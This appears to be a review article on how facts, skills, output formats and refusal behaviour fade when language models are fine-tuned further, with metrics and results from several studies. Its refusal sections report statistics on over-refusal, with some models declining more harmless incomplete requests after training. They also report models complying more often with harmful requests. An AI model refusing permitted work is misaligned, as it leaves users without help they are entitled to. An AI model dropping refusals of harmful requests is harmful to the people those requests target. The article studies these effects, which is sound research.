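# How fast facts, skills, formats and values are forgotten when language models are trained further

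## What does it mean for a language model to forget, and how can the loss be measured?

A language model forgets when, after further training on other material, it gets worse at something it used to do. A model that could name the capital of Mongolia may get it wrong after training on legal documents, and one that declined to explain how to build a bomb may comply after training on customer-service dialogues. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since the late 1980s, mostly under the name catastrophic forgetting. It matters for language models because hardly anyone uses one with only its initial training. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, and their customers often train it again for a trade or a task.

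Facts, skills, formats and values may fade at different speeds. Testing this requires a definition of forgetting, and researchers have not agreed on one.

### Weights, steps and stages

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It does this using its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Ordinary training does not reserve any weights for old material. The weights that encode the capital of Mongolia also help the model process legal documents, so a step that improves the model on legal documents can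 make it worse at geography.

Developers apply these steps in stages. Pretraining comes first, takes longest and runs over a huge body of text. Some developers add midtraining, a further stage on document-style text. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, mostly by three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token.
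- Preference optimization works from pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model throughout with a frozen copy of its starting point, which discourages large departures.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

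"Later training" means any training, whatever the method, done after the model learned the content in question. This includes all of post-training for a fact learned in pretraining, but only the subsequent training for a habit of refusing, which the model usually learns during post-training.

### Four kinds of content

Factual knowledge is the simplest kind, such as knowing that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. A reasoning skill is a procedure that works on cases new to the model. For example, a model with the skill can infer that a new key did not come from a drawer if every key in the drawer is brass and no brass key is new. Output format and style cover how an answer looks, such as whether it uses bullet points or long paragraphs.

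The fourth kind, safety and value-laden behavior, has two parts. Refusal behavior means declining requests the model's developers consider harmful. Values are the broader priorities a model states and acts on when considerations conflict, such as how much weight it gives animal suffering when a farmer asks for the cheapest way to house hens.

A second distinction is between what a model can do and what it does by default. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) builds a test suite around this distinction from 28 existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One group of tests, CAN, covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, including recalling facts and reasoning. Another, WILL, covers what it tends to do unasked, including refusal and style. A third, HOW, covers how reliably it carries out instructions. The distinction is useful because a model can, for example,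 lose the habit of formatting its answers but keep the ability. CapTrack measures the habit by counting bullets, tables and emojis in answers to open-ended requests. It measures the ability by wrapping mathematics and knowledge questions in a strict data format and checking whether a program can read the reply.

The same split between defaults and abilities complicates any comparison of facts with refusals. Evaluators test a fact, such as a country's capital, by asking for it directly, but they test refusals by checking whether the model declines without being reminded to. So when a model stops refusing but keeps its knowledge, part of the difference may come from comparing a default with an ability, rather than from the content being tested.

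### Counting losses item by item

The obvious measure of forgetting is the fall in a model's average score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable: remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Their alternative puts the same N questions to the model before and after the later training and sorts each question by its two results. Forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) are then two shares:

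F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

Average accuracy falls by exactly F minus BT. It can therefore stay flat when nothing changes, or when the model starts getting ten questions in a hundred wrong and ten others right.

Such cancelling happens in practice. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times per question. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average accuracy on 100 hard olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. The average concealed these losses, but the 6% does not measure forgetting, because the models are commercial products rather than one model tested before and after a known course of training.

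Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because a model can be right by luck. If it guesses correctly before the training and incorrectly after, the question lands in F although no knowledge has gone. Harmon and colleagues correct for this with a simple picture of the model, which either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Write a for accuracy before and b for accuracy after. Random guesses fail (k − 1) times out of k, so a share of wrong answers 1 − a implies a share of lucky hits (1 − a)/(k − 1). A lucky hit turns into apparent forgetting if the model then misses the question, which happens with probability 1 − b if the two results are independent:

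chance term = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The chance term for backward transfer has the same value. The adjusted measure is F or BT minus this term, with any negative result set to zero.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and the model still misses every question it missed before. Raw forgetting is then 10 points. Before the training, lucky guesses made up 0.2/3 of all questions, or about 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.3 gives a chance term of 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues also compute a ceiling on forgetting, which is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at the start without guessing. Here the ceiling is (4 × 0.8 − 1)/3, or about 73%, so the model has lost 8 of a possible 73 points.

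The correction is only as reliable as its independence assumption, which may not hold. A model that guessed at a question before training will often guess again afterward, and a random guess among four options is wrong three times in four, not the three times in ten that the correction assumes. Luck would then explain about 5 points of lost questions in a case like this one, not 2. It would also produce some gains, which the example rules out. A model with a fixed favorite among the options would repeat its lucky hits, so luck would explain almost none of the losses. In the conference version of the paper, Harmon and colleagues (2026) ran a check that depends less on the assumption. They counted only questions on which two runs with different random seeds agreed, both before and after training. Two random guesses among four options are both right only one time in sixteen, so this filter removes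 most of the luck. The two measures correlated highly across the sub-benchmarks.

Repeated runs are also worth doing because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one answer is a poor guide to how often the model is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model by drawing ten answers from each version to each of 2,000 questions, then checked what a single run would have shown. The single run missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model had reliably changed. It also showed 329 questions flipping between right and wrong, but the model had not reliably changed on 83 of them.

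For facts, an evaluator can also test beforehand how well the model knows each one. *SLiCK*, a method that Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests each fact with several differently composed prompts and grades it from "highly known", where every prompt gets the right answer, down to "unknown", where none does. A single score would mix how well the model learns new facts with how well it retains known facts that are absent from the new training data, so *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses these grades to measure the two separately.

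### A wrong answer is not always a lost fact

All of these counts are based on the model's output. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the content may be gone from the weights (erasure), or it may still be there but not appear in the output (suppression). In the strict sense, erasure means that no prompt or brief retraining can bring the content back. Harmon and colleagues state that their measure cannot distinguish the two, so a positive score may mean only that the test failed to draw out knowledge the model still has.

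Some models that had been trained further on programming code would answer a question about a US president with code. The code sometimes contained the answer, but the scoring software could not find it. These models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given an ordinary chat prompt, but much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples of the expected format.

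The measured loss can depend on the answer format and the scoring. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned models scored lower on commonsense questions after fine-tuning, by 3.0 percentage points. When the same questions required an answer in a constrained format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of instruction following. The newer model scored 3.9 points lower under strict scoring, but the two differed by only 0.04 points under looser scoring that ignores surface formatting.

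In each of these cases, a change in format was mistaken for a loss of something else. This complicates any comparison of how fast facts, skills, formats and values are forgotten. If a model's format changes early in further training, its scores for facts and reasoning can fall before its knowledge or reasoning has gotten worse.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Suppose a study finds that a model has lost 5% of its facts and 50% of its refusals. The two percentages count different things, so they don't show that refusals fade ten times as fast. Facts are many separate items, and a model can lose one without much effect on the others. Refusal is closer to a single policy, which an evaluator samples with a set of harmful requests. CapTrack uses 200 and has a second language model judge whether each reply complies. A modest shift in the policy can change the replies to a large share of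 these requests at once, so a drop from 100% to 50% does not mean that the model has forgotten a hundred separate refusals. Values are harder still to measure, because a question about hens and costs has no answer key, and the score depends on which dilemmas the evaluator chose and how a judge reads the replies.

CapTrack expresses every loss relative to the starting score. This puts the results on a common scale, but Thede and colleagues acknowledge that it makes whatever started high look more stable. A fall of 5 points from 90 is a relative loss of under 6%, while the same fall from 30 is nearly 17%.

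Adding worked examples to a bad prompt works better for some tests than others. A few examples can restore a model's answers to geography questions without revealing the answer being tested, such as the capital of Mongolia. But examples of refusals would push the model toward refusing, which is the behavior under test. Harmon and colleagues therefore run safety tests only when both models in a comparison have already had instruction training and don't need examples.

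Forgetting also depends on the dose, the amount of later training. Papers report it in examples, tokens, steps or summed learning rate (the learning rate added up over all steps), and these do not convert into one another. A thousand steps at a tiny learning rate may change a model less than fifty at a large one. Even two runs with the same summed learning rate can match on one kind of loss and differ widely on another. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. Halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps before the models stopped producing the missing rules, as one would expect if only the summed learning rate mattered, but it roughly quadrupled the number of steps before the internal representation of those rules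 decayed.

Some researchers instead measure the dose by its effect on the model, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that this divergence, measured on the new task, reliably predicts forgetting under both SFT and RL. But in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) its correlation with the losses on other tasks is only 0.52, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL model that moved further than its SFT counterpart and still retained more of the earlier task. KL divergence is useful to report, but it is not yet a common unit of dose.

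A third option is to match runs by their performance in the new field. Thede and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, and chose these rates so that the resulting models would perform about equally well in that field. This doesn't equalize the amount of training, but it suits a practitioner who needs a certain result and wants to know how much the model will forget in reaching it.

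The last difficulty is that a change in behavior may be what the new data taught. Suppose the later training examples are short plain paragraphs, and the model stops using bullet points. This training is conflicting with respect to the format, because it demonstrates the opposite, but benign with respect to the fact that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, because it doesn't contradict it. If the format changes faster than the fact, that isn't evidence that formats are fragile. Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic drift that harms the model's behavior or its usefulness, and they concede that a drop in wordiness may be welcome in some applications. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that decades of work have produced no unified definition, and they propose a stricter one, on which a justified change of belief is not in itself forgetting.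 If a country moves its capital and the model's answer changes accordingly, the model has not forgotten anything by their definition, even though scoring it against the old answer key would show a loss.

### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing how fast facts, skills, formats and values are forgotten first requires testing them all in one model after the same further training. Figures for facts and refusals taken from different papers also differ in model, data, learning rate and scoring, any of which could produce the gap. The new data should be either benign for all the contents being compared or in conflict with all of them. The strength of each should also be measured beforehand, since a model cannot lose a fact it never had, and a weakly held fact is a poor match for a firmly trained refusal.

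The second is to measure at several checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. A single before-and-after comparison doesn't show how quickly the loss occurred, and performance may not change smoothly in between. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned a model on new facts and saw its recall of some old ones collapse, partly recover with no further exposure to them, and then slowly decline. A single measurement would have led to a different conclusion at each of those stages. Each measurement also needs repeated runs and a prompt that lets the model show what it has retained.

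Finally, a fair comparison needs a test of whether the content is still stored. The most direct is a relearning test, which retrains the model briefly on a little of the old material and measures how fast it recovers the rest. Fast recovery shows that the content was suppressed rather than erased, provided that a model that never had it takes much longer to learn it from the same few examples. The test has to cover both facts and refusals, because otherwise a study could compare how fast one kind of content is erased from the weights with how fast another stops appearing in the output.

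## Which contents change most when one model is tested on all of them?

Style changes most, at least under SFT, the most common kind of later training. When researchers train a finished assistant further this way, its answers often become much shorter and plainer, while its scores for knowledge and reasoning usually fall by less. This order varies with the model family, the training method and the new data. Mathematics is one of the weaker areas in one large study but shows the largest gains in another.

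### Style fell furthest after SFT

The test suite CapTrack covers the widest range of contents. Thede and colleagues ran it on seven assistants with 4 to 80 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. They trained each assistant on 60,000 example answers, half legal and half general. In separate runs, they replaced the legal half with medical examples. The table gives the changes in score after SFT on the legal set, relative to the starting score and averaged over the models in each family.

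| What the tests measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Reasoning | −8.2% | lower | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Producing a requested data format | −9.2% | −1% to −5% | −1% to −5% |
| Covering the key points of an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
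| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The models' tendency to use formatting declined more than their ability to produce it on request. Gemma's use of formatting fell by almost half, but its success rate on requests for a strict data format fell by 5% at most. Llama showed the same pattern, though its ability declined more than Gemma's.

Some abilities fell almost as far as the habits did. Llama's accuracy on questions in languages other than English dropped by as much as 29.4%. After legal training, the largest Qwen model's score fell by 16.4% on the multilingual tests but rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in English, so testing only English knowledge would have missed the loss.

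The table doesn't show whether models forget more facts or more reasoning skills, because its categories mix the two. "Knowledge and skills" includes mathematics and programming, which account for most of the fall, so factual knowledge fell less than the category as a whole. The fall in reasoning came largely from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines that a model can get wrong because it lacks a fact.

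Relative percentages also exaggerate the contrast between style and knowledge. Suppose a model uses bullet points in 20% of its answers and gets 70% of knowledge questions right. A relative fall of 41.3% in bullet-point use is about 8 percentage points, and a relative fall of 4.3% in knowledge accuracy is about 3. Bullet-point use still falls more, but the drop is less than three times as large in percentage points, compared with nearly ten times in relative terms.

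Qwen's stability is harder to explain. The Qwen models don't seem to have learned less than the Gemma models. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the three Qwen models' scores changed by between −0.7% and 3.2% after SFT, while the two Gemma models, which lost much of their style, improved by 1.2% and 1.5%. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since the larger models were not consistently more stable. The two families were trained differently before the experiment, in ways their developers have not fully disclosed, and some of that earlier training may have fixed the models' habits more firmly.

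### Refusals moved in both directions

Thede and colleagues tested whether models refuse too little or too much. On harmful requests, a lower score means the model complies more often. After DPO, this score fell by 1.1% in Qwen and 7.1% in Llama.

The other test used incomplete requests. Thede and colleagues took long passages that ended with a question and removed the question by cutting off the last 100 tokens. After SFT, Llama and Gemma refused these requests more often. Attempts to respond fell by 17.5% in Llama and by 54.9% in Gemma, the largest decline the paper reports for the legal training. Qwen did not show this effect.

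The result on harmful requests comes from DPO and the result on incomplete ones from SFT, so they don't show a single model becoming laxer and stricter at once. They do show that later training can either reduce refusals or increase them. A model trained on legal answers may become more willing to help with a dangerous request or less willing to deal with a harmless one, and an average over both kinds of request would hide these changes.

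It is also unclear how much of Gemma's change counts as a loss. The best reply to a passage with no question is to point out that the question is missing. A refusal may be closer to that than an invented answer, and Thede and colleagues accept that more refusals can reflect a more cautious policy. The modest decline on harmful requests came after training on ordinary professional data, so it is little evidence of what happens when training deliberately demonstrates compliance.

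### The training method changes the result

SFT caused most of the forgetting in this experiment. DPO alone lowered scores by an average of 2.43% across the suite. But the main runs used different amounts of data and learning rates for the two methods, so Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. In that comparison, SFT lowered scores by 12.66% and DPO by 2.71%.

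In the main runs, DPO improved LegalBench scores more than SFT did in five of the seven models, so its smaller side effects did not come from teaching less law. Thede and colleagues think the likely reason is its frozen copy of the starting model. Their matched test supports this but doesn't quite isolate the copy's effect, because SFT still learns from single answers and DPO from pairs.

A smaller experiment with RL, on one mid-sized model from each family, gave an average loss of about 4%. Abilities and default habits changed little, but the Llama model declined more in following instructions and producing requested formats. Style, the weak point under SFT, was therefore not the weak point under RL.

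### Mathematics rose and "culture" fell in released models

Thede and colleagues trained their own models, whereas Harmon and colleagues compared each of almost 30 released models with the version its developers had started from. They used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects and counted losses and gains question by question. Most losses were low to moderate.

Two models built from Llama 3.1 8B show the pattern. Meta instruction-tuned one to make its assistant, and DeepSeek trained the other on worked reasoning from its larger R1 model. The figures are percentage points, corrected for guessing.

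| Subject group | Assistant: lost | Assistant: gained | Reasoning model: lost | Reasoning model: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 29.0 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 28.9 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.3 | 35.0 |

The results show a sharp decline on a few tasks rather than a general loss of factual knowledge. The group labels make it look as if later training trades facts for reasoning, but they are misleading. "Culture" consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general trivia, but also a reading comprehension test and an object-counting task. History, geography, law and religion are in the liberal arts group, where losses and gains nearly cancel out. In science and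 technology, which also requires many facts, both models gained far more than they lost.

Some of the gains may also come from better use of existing knowledge rather than new learning. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this, because a base model often needs a carefully built prompt to produce what it has already learned, and an assistant doesn't.

They also scored a group of safety questions when both models in a comparison were already assistants. Losses on these were close to the average. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, lost 8.7 points on safety and 8.4 overall. A code-reasoning model of the same size from Nvidia's Nemotron series lost 14.2 on safety and 17.7 overall. The questions were multiple-choice and covered moral disputes, business ethics, common falsehoods and similar topics, so a model can choose the right options and still comply with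 a harmful request. The safety group is the closest any of these comparisons comes to testing values, but it doesn't test which priority a model acts on when two conflict.

### Why mathematics fell in one study and rose in the other

Mathematics was among the main sources of ability loss in CapTrack, yet it showed the largest gains in the comparisons by Harmon and colleagues. Differences in the later training explain much of this conflict. The reasoning model in the table above learned from long worked solutions, which are direct practice for mathematics. The assistants in CapTrack could already solve many of the problems, so they had less to gain and more to lose, and half of their new examples dealt with case law, legal documents and summaries.

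The starting point also matters, but it is only part of the explanation. Harmon and colleagues also examined s1.1, a family of reasoning models made by training existing assistants on a small set of worked solutions. The 32-billion-weight version lost 3.2 points in mathematics and gained 9.4. So a finished assistant can still improve when the new data makes it reason at length.

Further training in a subject does not always prevent losses in that subject. OpenMath2, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained further in mathematics, lost 17.1 points on the mathematics questions and gained only 6.9. The Nemotron code-reasoning model lost 16.6 and gained 10.4. Part of the apparent loss in such narrowly trained models occurred because they did not answer in the expected form. Harmon and colleagues found answers inside code and replies that gave a number where the test required a letter.

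Thede and colleagues similarly found that models forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning after training on Tulu 3, a broad public dataset that includes mathematics, than after training on legal data. Practice probably helps only if it keeps the model working problems out in full. SFT on legal data made Llama do this less, reducing the number of reasoning steps in its solutions by 13.6%.

### Learning facts from short answers

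Measurements of answer length make this explanation more plausible. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three assistants with roughly 4 billion weights each. The training data was 9,600 question-and-answer pairs, either from documents on energy and engineering or from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Each model learned each subject separately, which made six runs of 300 steps.

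The models' average accuracy on questions about the new facts rose by 15.2 percentage points, but their other abilities fell sharply. The table shows the average change in points, the typical answer length, and the change when training included a safeguard called replay.

| Test | Change after SFT | Median words, before and after | Change with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.9 | 190 → 20 | −2.6 |
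| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −36.0 | 122 → 54 | −0.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | −30.5 | 46 → 23 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 | 242 → 42 | −0.2 |
| Subject knowledge (MMLU) | −0.4 | no written answer | −1.3 |

The new answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340, so the models learned to be brief as well as learning the facts. When asked to write a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital letter. Across 60 models trained by various methods, those whose answers shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84 on three of the tests.

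MMLU scores barely moved, but MMLU was also the only one of the five tests that didn't require the model to write an answer. Shi and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the printed options, so a model that had stopped explaining its answers could still do well. The smaller change on MMLU could therefore reflect the scoring method, so it doesn't show that facts survive further training and reasoning does not.

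Answer format accounts for much of the decline on BIG-Bench Hard. The scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%. Accuracy among the remaining replies also fell, from 76% to 64%, so format doesn't explain the whole decline. Brevity was likewise only part of the problem in following instructions, since the pass rate fell by 11 points for requirements about length but by at least 55 points for requirements about structure or specific content.

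Replay prevented most of this damage. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions. During training, an added loss term kept the model's token probabilities on those saved answers close to the original ones. The models learned the new facts just as well, gaining 15.5 points, and the average decline across the five tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4.

Replay also changed the order of the losses. Subject knowledge went from the least affected of the five to the second most affected, behind instruction following. The differences between such small losses may be noise, but they don't support a fixed ranking with facts as the most durable content. When Shi and colleagues replayed ready-made answers from the instruction collection instead of the model's own, the smallest of the three models lost 18.2 points on MMLU in one subject and 12.3 in the other.

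All three models are small by current standards, and Shi and colleagues did not test refusals. Their experiment still suggests that shorter answers may explain several of the declines in CapTrack, where style, coverage and reasoning steps fell in the same models.

### The size of a loss is not its speed

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) had already shown that which contents change most depends on the new data. It tracked knowledge, reasoning and refusals in one model, Llama 2 7B chat, trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. One version was trained on 100 recent news articles and another on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

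Training on news articles harmed reasoning more than training on OpenOrca's instructions did, but it harmed refusals less. Accuracy on hard science questions dropped substantially during the news training but only slightly during the OpenOrca training. Out of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the news version 24 and the OpenOrca version 16. Neither version refused anything that the original had accepted, so the news version had lost 25% of the original refusals and the OpenOrca version 50%. Kalajdzievski attributes these differences to OpenOrca containing many examples of reasoning and also training the model to follow instructions. The exact figures for refusals are unreliable because they come from only 50 requests to a single model.

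Kalajdzievski also measured how forgetting grows during training. The measure was how poorly the new model predicted the original model's choice of next token on Wikipedia text. With P for the number of trained weights and N for the number of steps, forgetting followed this curve:

forgetting = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. As N increases, the term b/N shrinks and forgetting rises toward a ceiling, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve accounts for about 96% of the variation on OpenOrca and 98% on the news articles. But it leaves out the first 50 of the 260 steps, and a stylistic habit could change a lot in that time.

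The curve shows only how well the model predicts encyclopedic text. Kalajdzievski tested reasoning every 50 steps but reported refusals only for the original model and the trained versions, so the experiment gives no rate for refusals to compare with the curve.

The other studies mainly compare two points in time. Harmon and colleagues tested released models and their starting versions, Thede and colleagues tested after one pass through the data, and Shi and colleagues tested after 300 steps. Their figures therefore show how much scores changed, not how fast. Suppose one score falls by 40% in the first 100 steps and then stays level, while another falls by 4% every 1,000 steps. A test at step 1,000 would show the first loss as ten times as large, even though only the second score is still falling by then. The 41.3% drop in Llama's formatting could have happened almost at once or built up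 over the whole training set.

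## Why does output format change within a few hundred steps?

When researchers test a model repeatedly during training, its answer format usually changes early, often within a few hundred steps. This is probably because the examples in a narrow dataset differ in content but share a format, so every example trains the model to use that format.

### What the examples have in common

In a dataset of true-or-false questions, one question may be about a cellist and the next about a dam, but every answer is "True" or "False". Training on each example changes the weights to make its answer more likely. Part of this change depends on the question, but the rest is the same for all examples, which makes "True" and "False" more likely and all other words less likely.

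Write s for the shared part and dᵢ for the part specific to example i. Over n examples, the pushes add up to:

n × s + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the size of their sum grows only with the square root of n. If s and each dᵢ have size 1, then after 10,000 examples the shared part adds up to 10,000 and the specific parts to about 100. This ratio is only illustrative, because the pushes change as the model learns and most training software rescales them. An old fact that never appears in the new data, such as the capital of Mongolia, gets no consistent push, only the side effects of the other pushes.

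The shared push toward the format also shrinks as the model learns it. Once the model gives nearly all its probability to the two words, it has little left to learn about format, and it mostly learns content in later steps.

### "True" as an answer to trivia

Wang, Si and colleagues named this effect format specialization in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022). They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. During training they also tested it on trivia questions, each preceded by an example of the kind of answer they wanted. After 300 steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of these questions. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

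Wang and colleagues tested whether the model was learning the format first. They shuffled the answers in a copy of the dataset, so that the model could learn the format from it but not the task. They then compared the directions each version pushed the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was close to 1 at the start of training, so the model was learning almost nothing but format from the real data. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

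The proposed remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The first freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable numbers placed in front of the input. Because training teaches format first, most of the format ends up in the soft prompt. The second stage freezes the soft prompt, leaves it attached and trains the model itself, which now has little format left to learn. For tasks with a different format, the user removes the soft prompt.

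The two-stage model scored 92.8% on RTE, slightly above the 92.1% from standard fine-tuning. The table shows scores on other tasks when the prompt includes one worked example.

| Test | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar task, same answer format (CB) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
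| News summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Training the soft prompt and the model together left the trivia score below 1%, but mixing two tasks helped. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on RTE and French translation at once, without a soft prompt, it still scored 15.8% on trivia. Training on translation alone had cut the trivia score from 19.0% to 3.2% in a test with four worked examples. The smaller loss with mixed data supports the shared-push explanation, because that data had no single format. However, mixing two formats did not protect summarization, where the score still fell to 0.4.

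The two-stage model's trivia score shows that a model can learn the task without losing the trivia. It doesn't prove that the standard model still had the facts stored, because the two models come from separate training runs.

Recent assistants specialize in the same way. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three of them to estimate nutritional values from English descriptions of meals. Afterward, one responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Before this training, the models recognized 98.8% of requests unrelated to food as unrelated, but afterward they recognized only 22.6%.

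### The text pattern shifts before knowledge declines

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tested whether knowledge survives the change of format. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 for ten passes through Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 256 examples per step.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to restore models from different points in this training by giving each one a single pass over about 40,000 passages of ordinary web text. These had as many tokens as one epoch of the instruction data. They chose passages that Llama already predicted well and had probably seen in pretraining, so that the text would bring back the old pattern without teaching much new. Afterward, each model predicted held-out web text about as well as the original model did, however long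 it had been fine-tuned.

After restoration, scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and ARC, depended on how long the model had been trained. Models from early in the training matched or exceeded their original scores, which Zhang and colleagues call pseudo forgetting. Later models stayed below their original scores, which Zhang and colleagues call actual forgetting. The transition came after about four epochs in the smaller model and two in the larger, or roughly 800 and 400 steps given Alpaca's 52,000 or so examples. The answer format changed much sooner. The probability of an answer in the expected form passed 95% within a few steps and stayed there, while the model's choice among the possible answers kept shifting.

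The exact transition points are uncertain because the smaller model's MMLU scores were all within about six percentage points of one another. "Actual forgetting" here means only that one pass of web text did not restore the score, which doesn't show that the knowledge was erased. But the order matches *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, in which a model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two epochs and lost known facts only later.

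### Losing the habit but keeping the ability

A model that stops using a format by default can often still produce it, as CapTrack's figures for bullet points and data formats suggested. Sheikh (2026) found an extreme case in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*. Reasoning models write out their working in a marked block before they answer. Sheikh trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model once on each of 4,480 of its own correct mathematics solutions, and it then opened this block in every answer. After twenty more training steps on everyday instructions, at three times the earlier learning rate, it never opened the block on its own. But when Sheikh opened the block for it, the model solved 94.7% of the test problems, compared with 94.6% before those twenty steps.

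A second version had seen only 579 solutions, about eight times each. After the same twenty steps it solved 59.3% of the problems, even with the block opened. Another twenty steps on examples of the reasoning format, with almost no mathematics in them, closed 98% of the gap to the first version, which suggests that little ability had been lost. Sheikh guesses that repetition had such an effect because repeated texts give the same pushes, which add up over passes instead of partly cancelling. This resembles the shared-push explanation.

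*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) traces the loss of the habit of reasoning before answering to particular tokens in the training data. Four reasoning models were trained on chemistry answers that contained explanations but no reasoning block. The standard template for one of them, Qwen3-8B, inserts an empty block when the reasoning is missing, so training rewarded the model for leaving the block empty. By the end of training, it never produced complete reasoning on chemistry questions, although its chemistry accuracy had risen. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 60% of its replies still contained complete reasoning. Of those replies, 98% were correct, compared with 80% of all its replies. Some of that difference may arise because the model was more likely to reason on easier problems.

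When Twist and colleagues kept the empty block in the data but excluded it from the loss, Qwen3-8B kept reasoning on most GSM8K problems. This is good evidence that the empty block caused the change in that model. The exclusion did not help Olmo-3-7B, which produced complete reasoning on 69% of the problems with it and 80% without it.

Very narrow training can also damage a model's ability to produce a format on request. The trivia prompts that Wang and colleagues used included an example of the right format, and the model still answered "True". In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned versions of OLMo, a 1-billion-weight model, on single tasks. Training on classification, where the answer is a label, lowered scores on writing tasks by an average of 61.4%, even with four worked examples in the prompt. Training on writing tasks left classification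 scores unchanged. This difference is partly due to the scoring, because Sun and Dredze read the classification answer from the label probabilities. The original model had also been guessing at random on classification, so its scores had little room to fall.

### When the grader cannot find the answer

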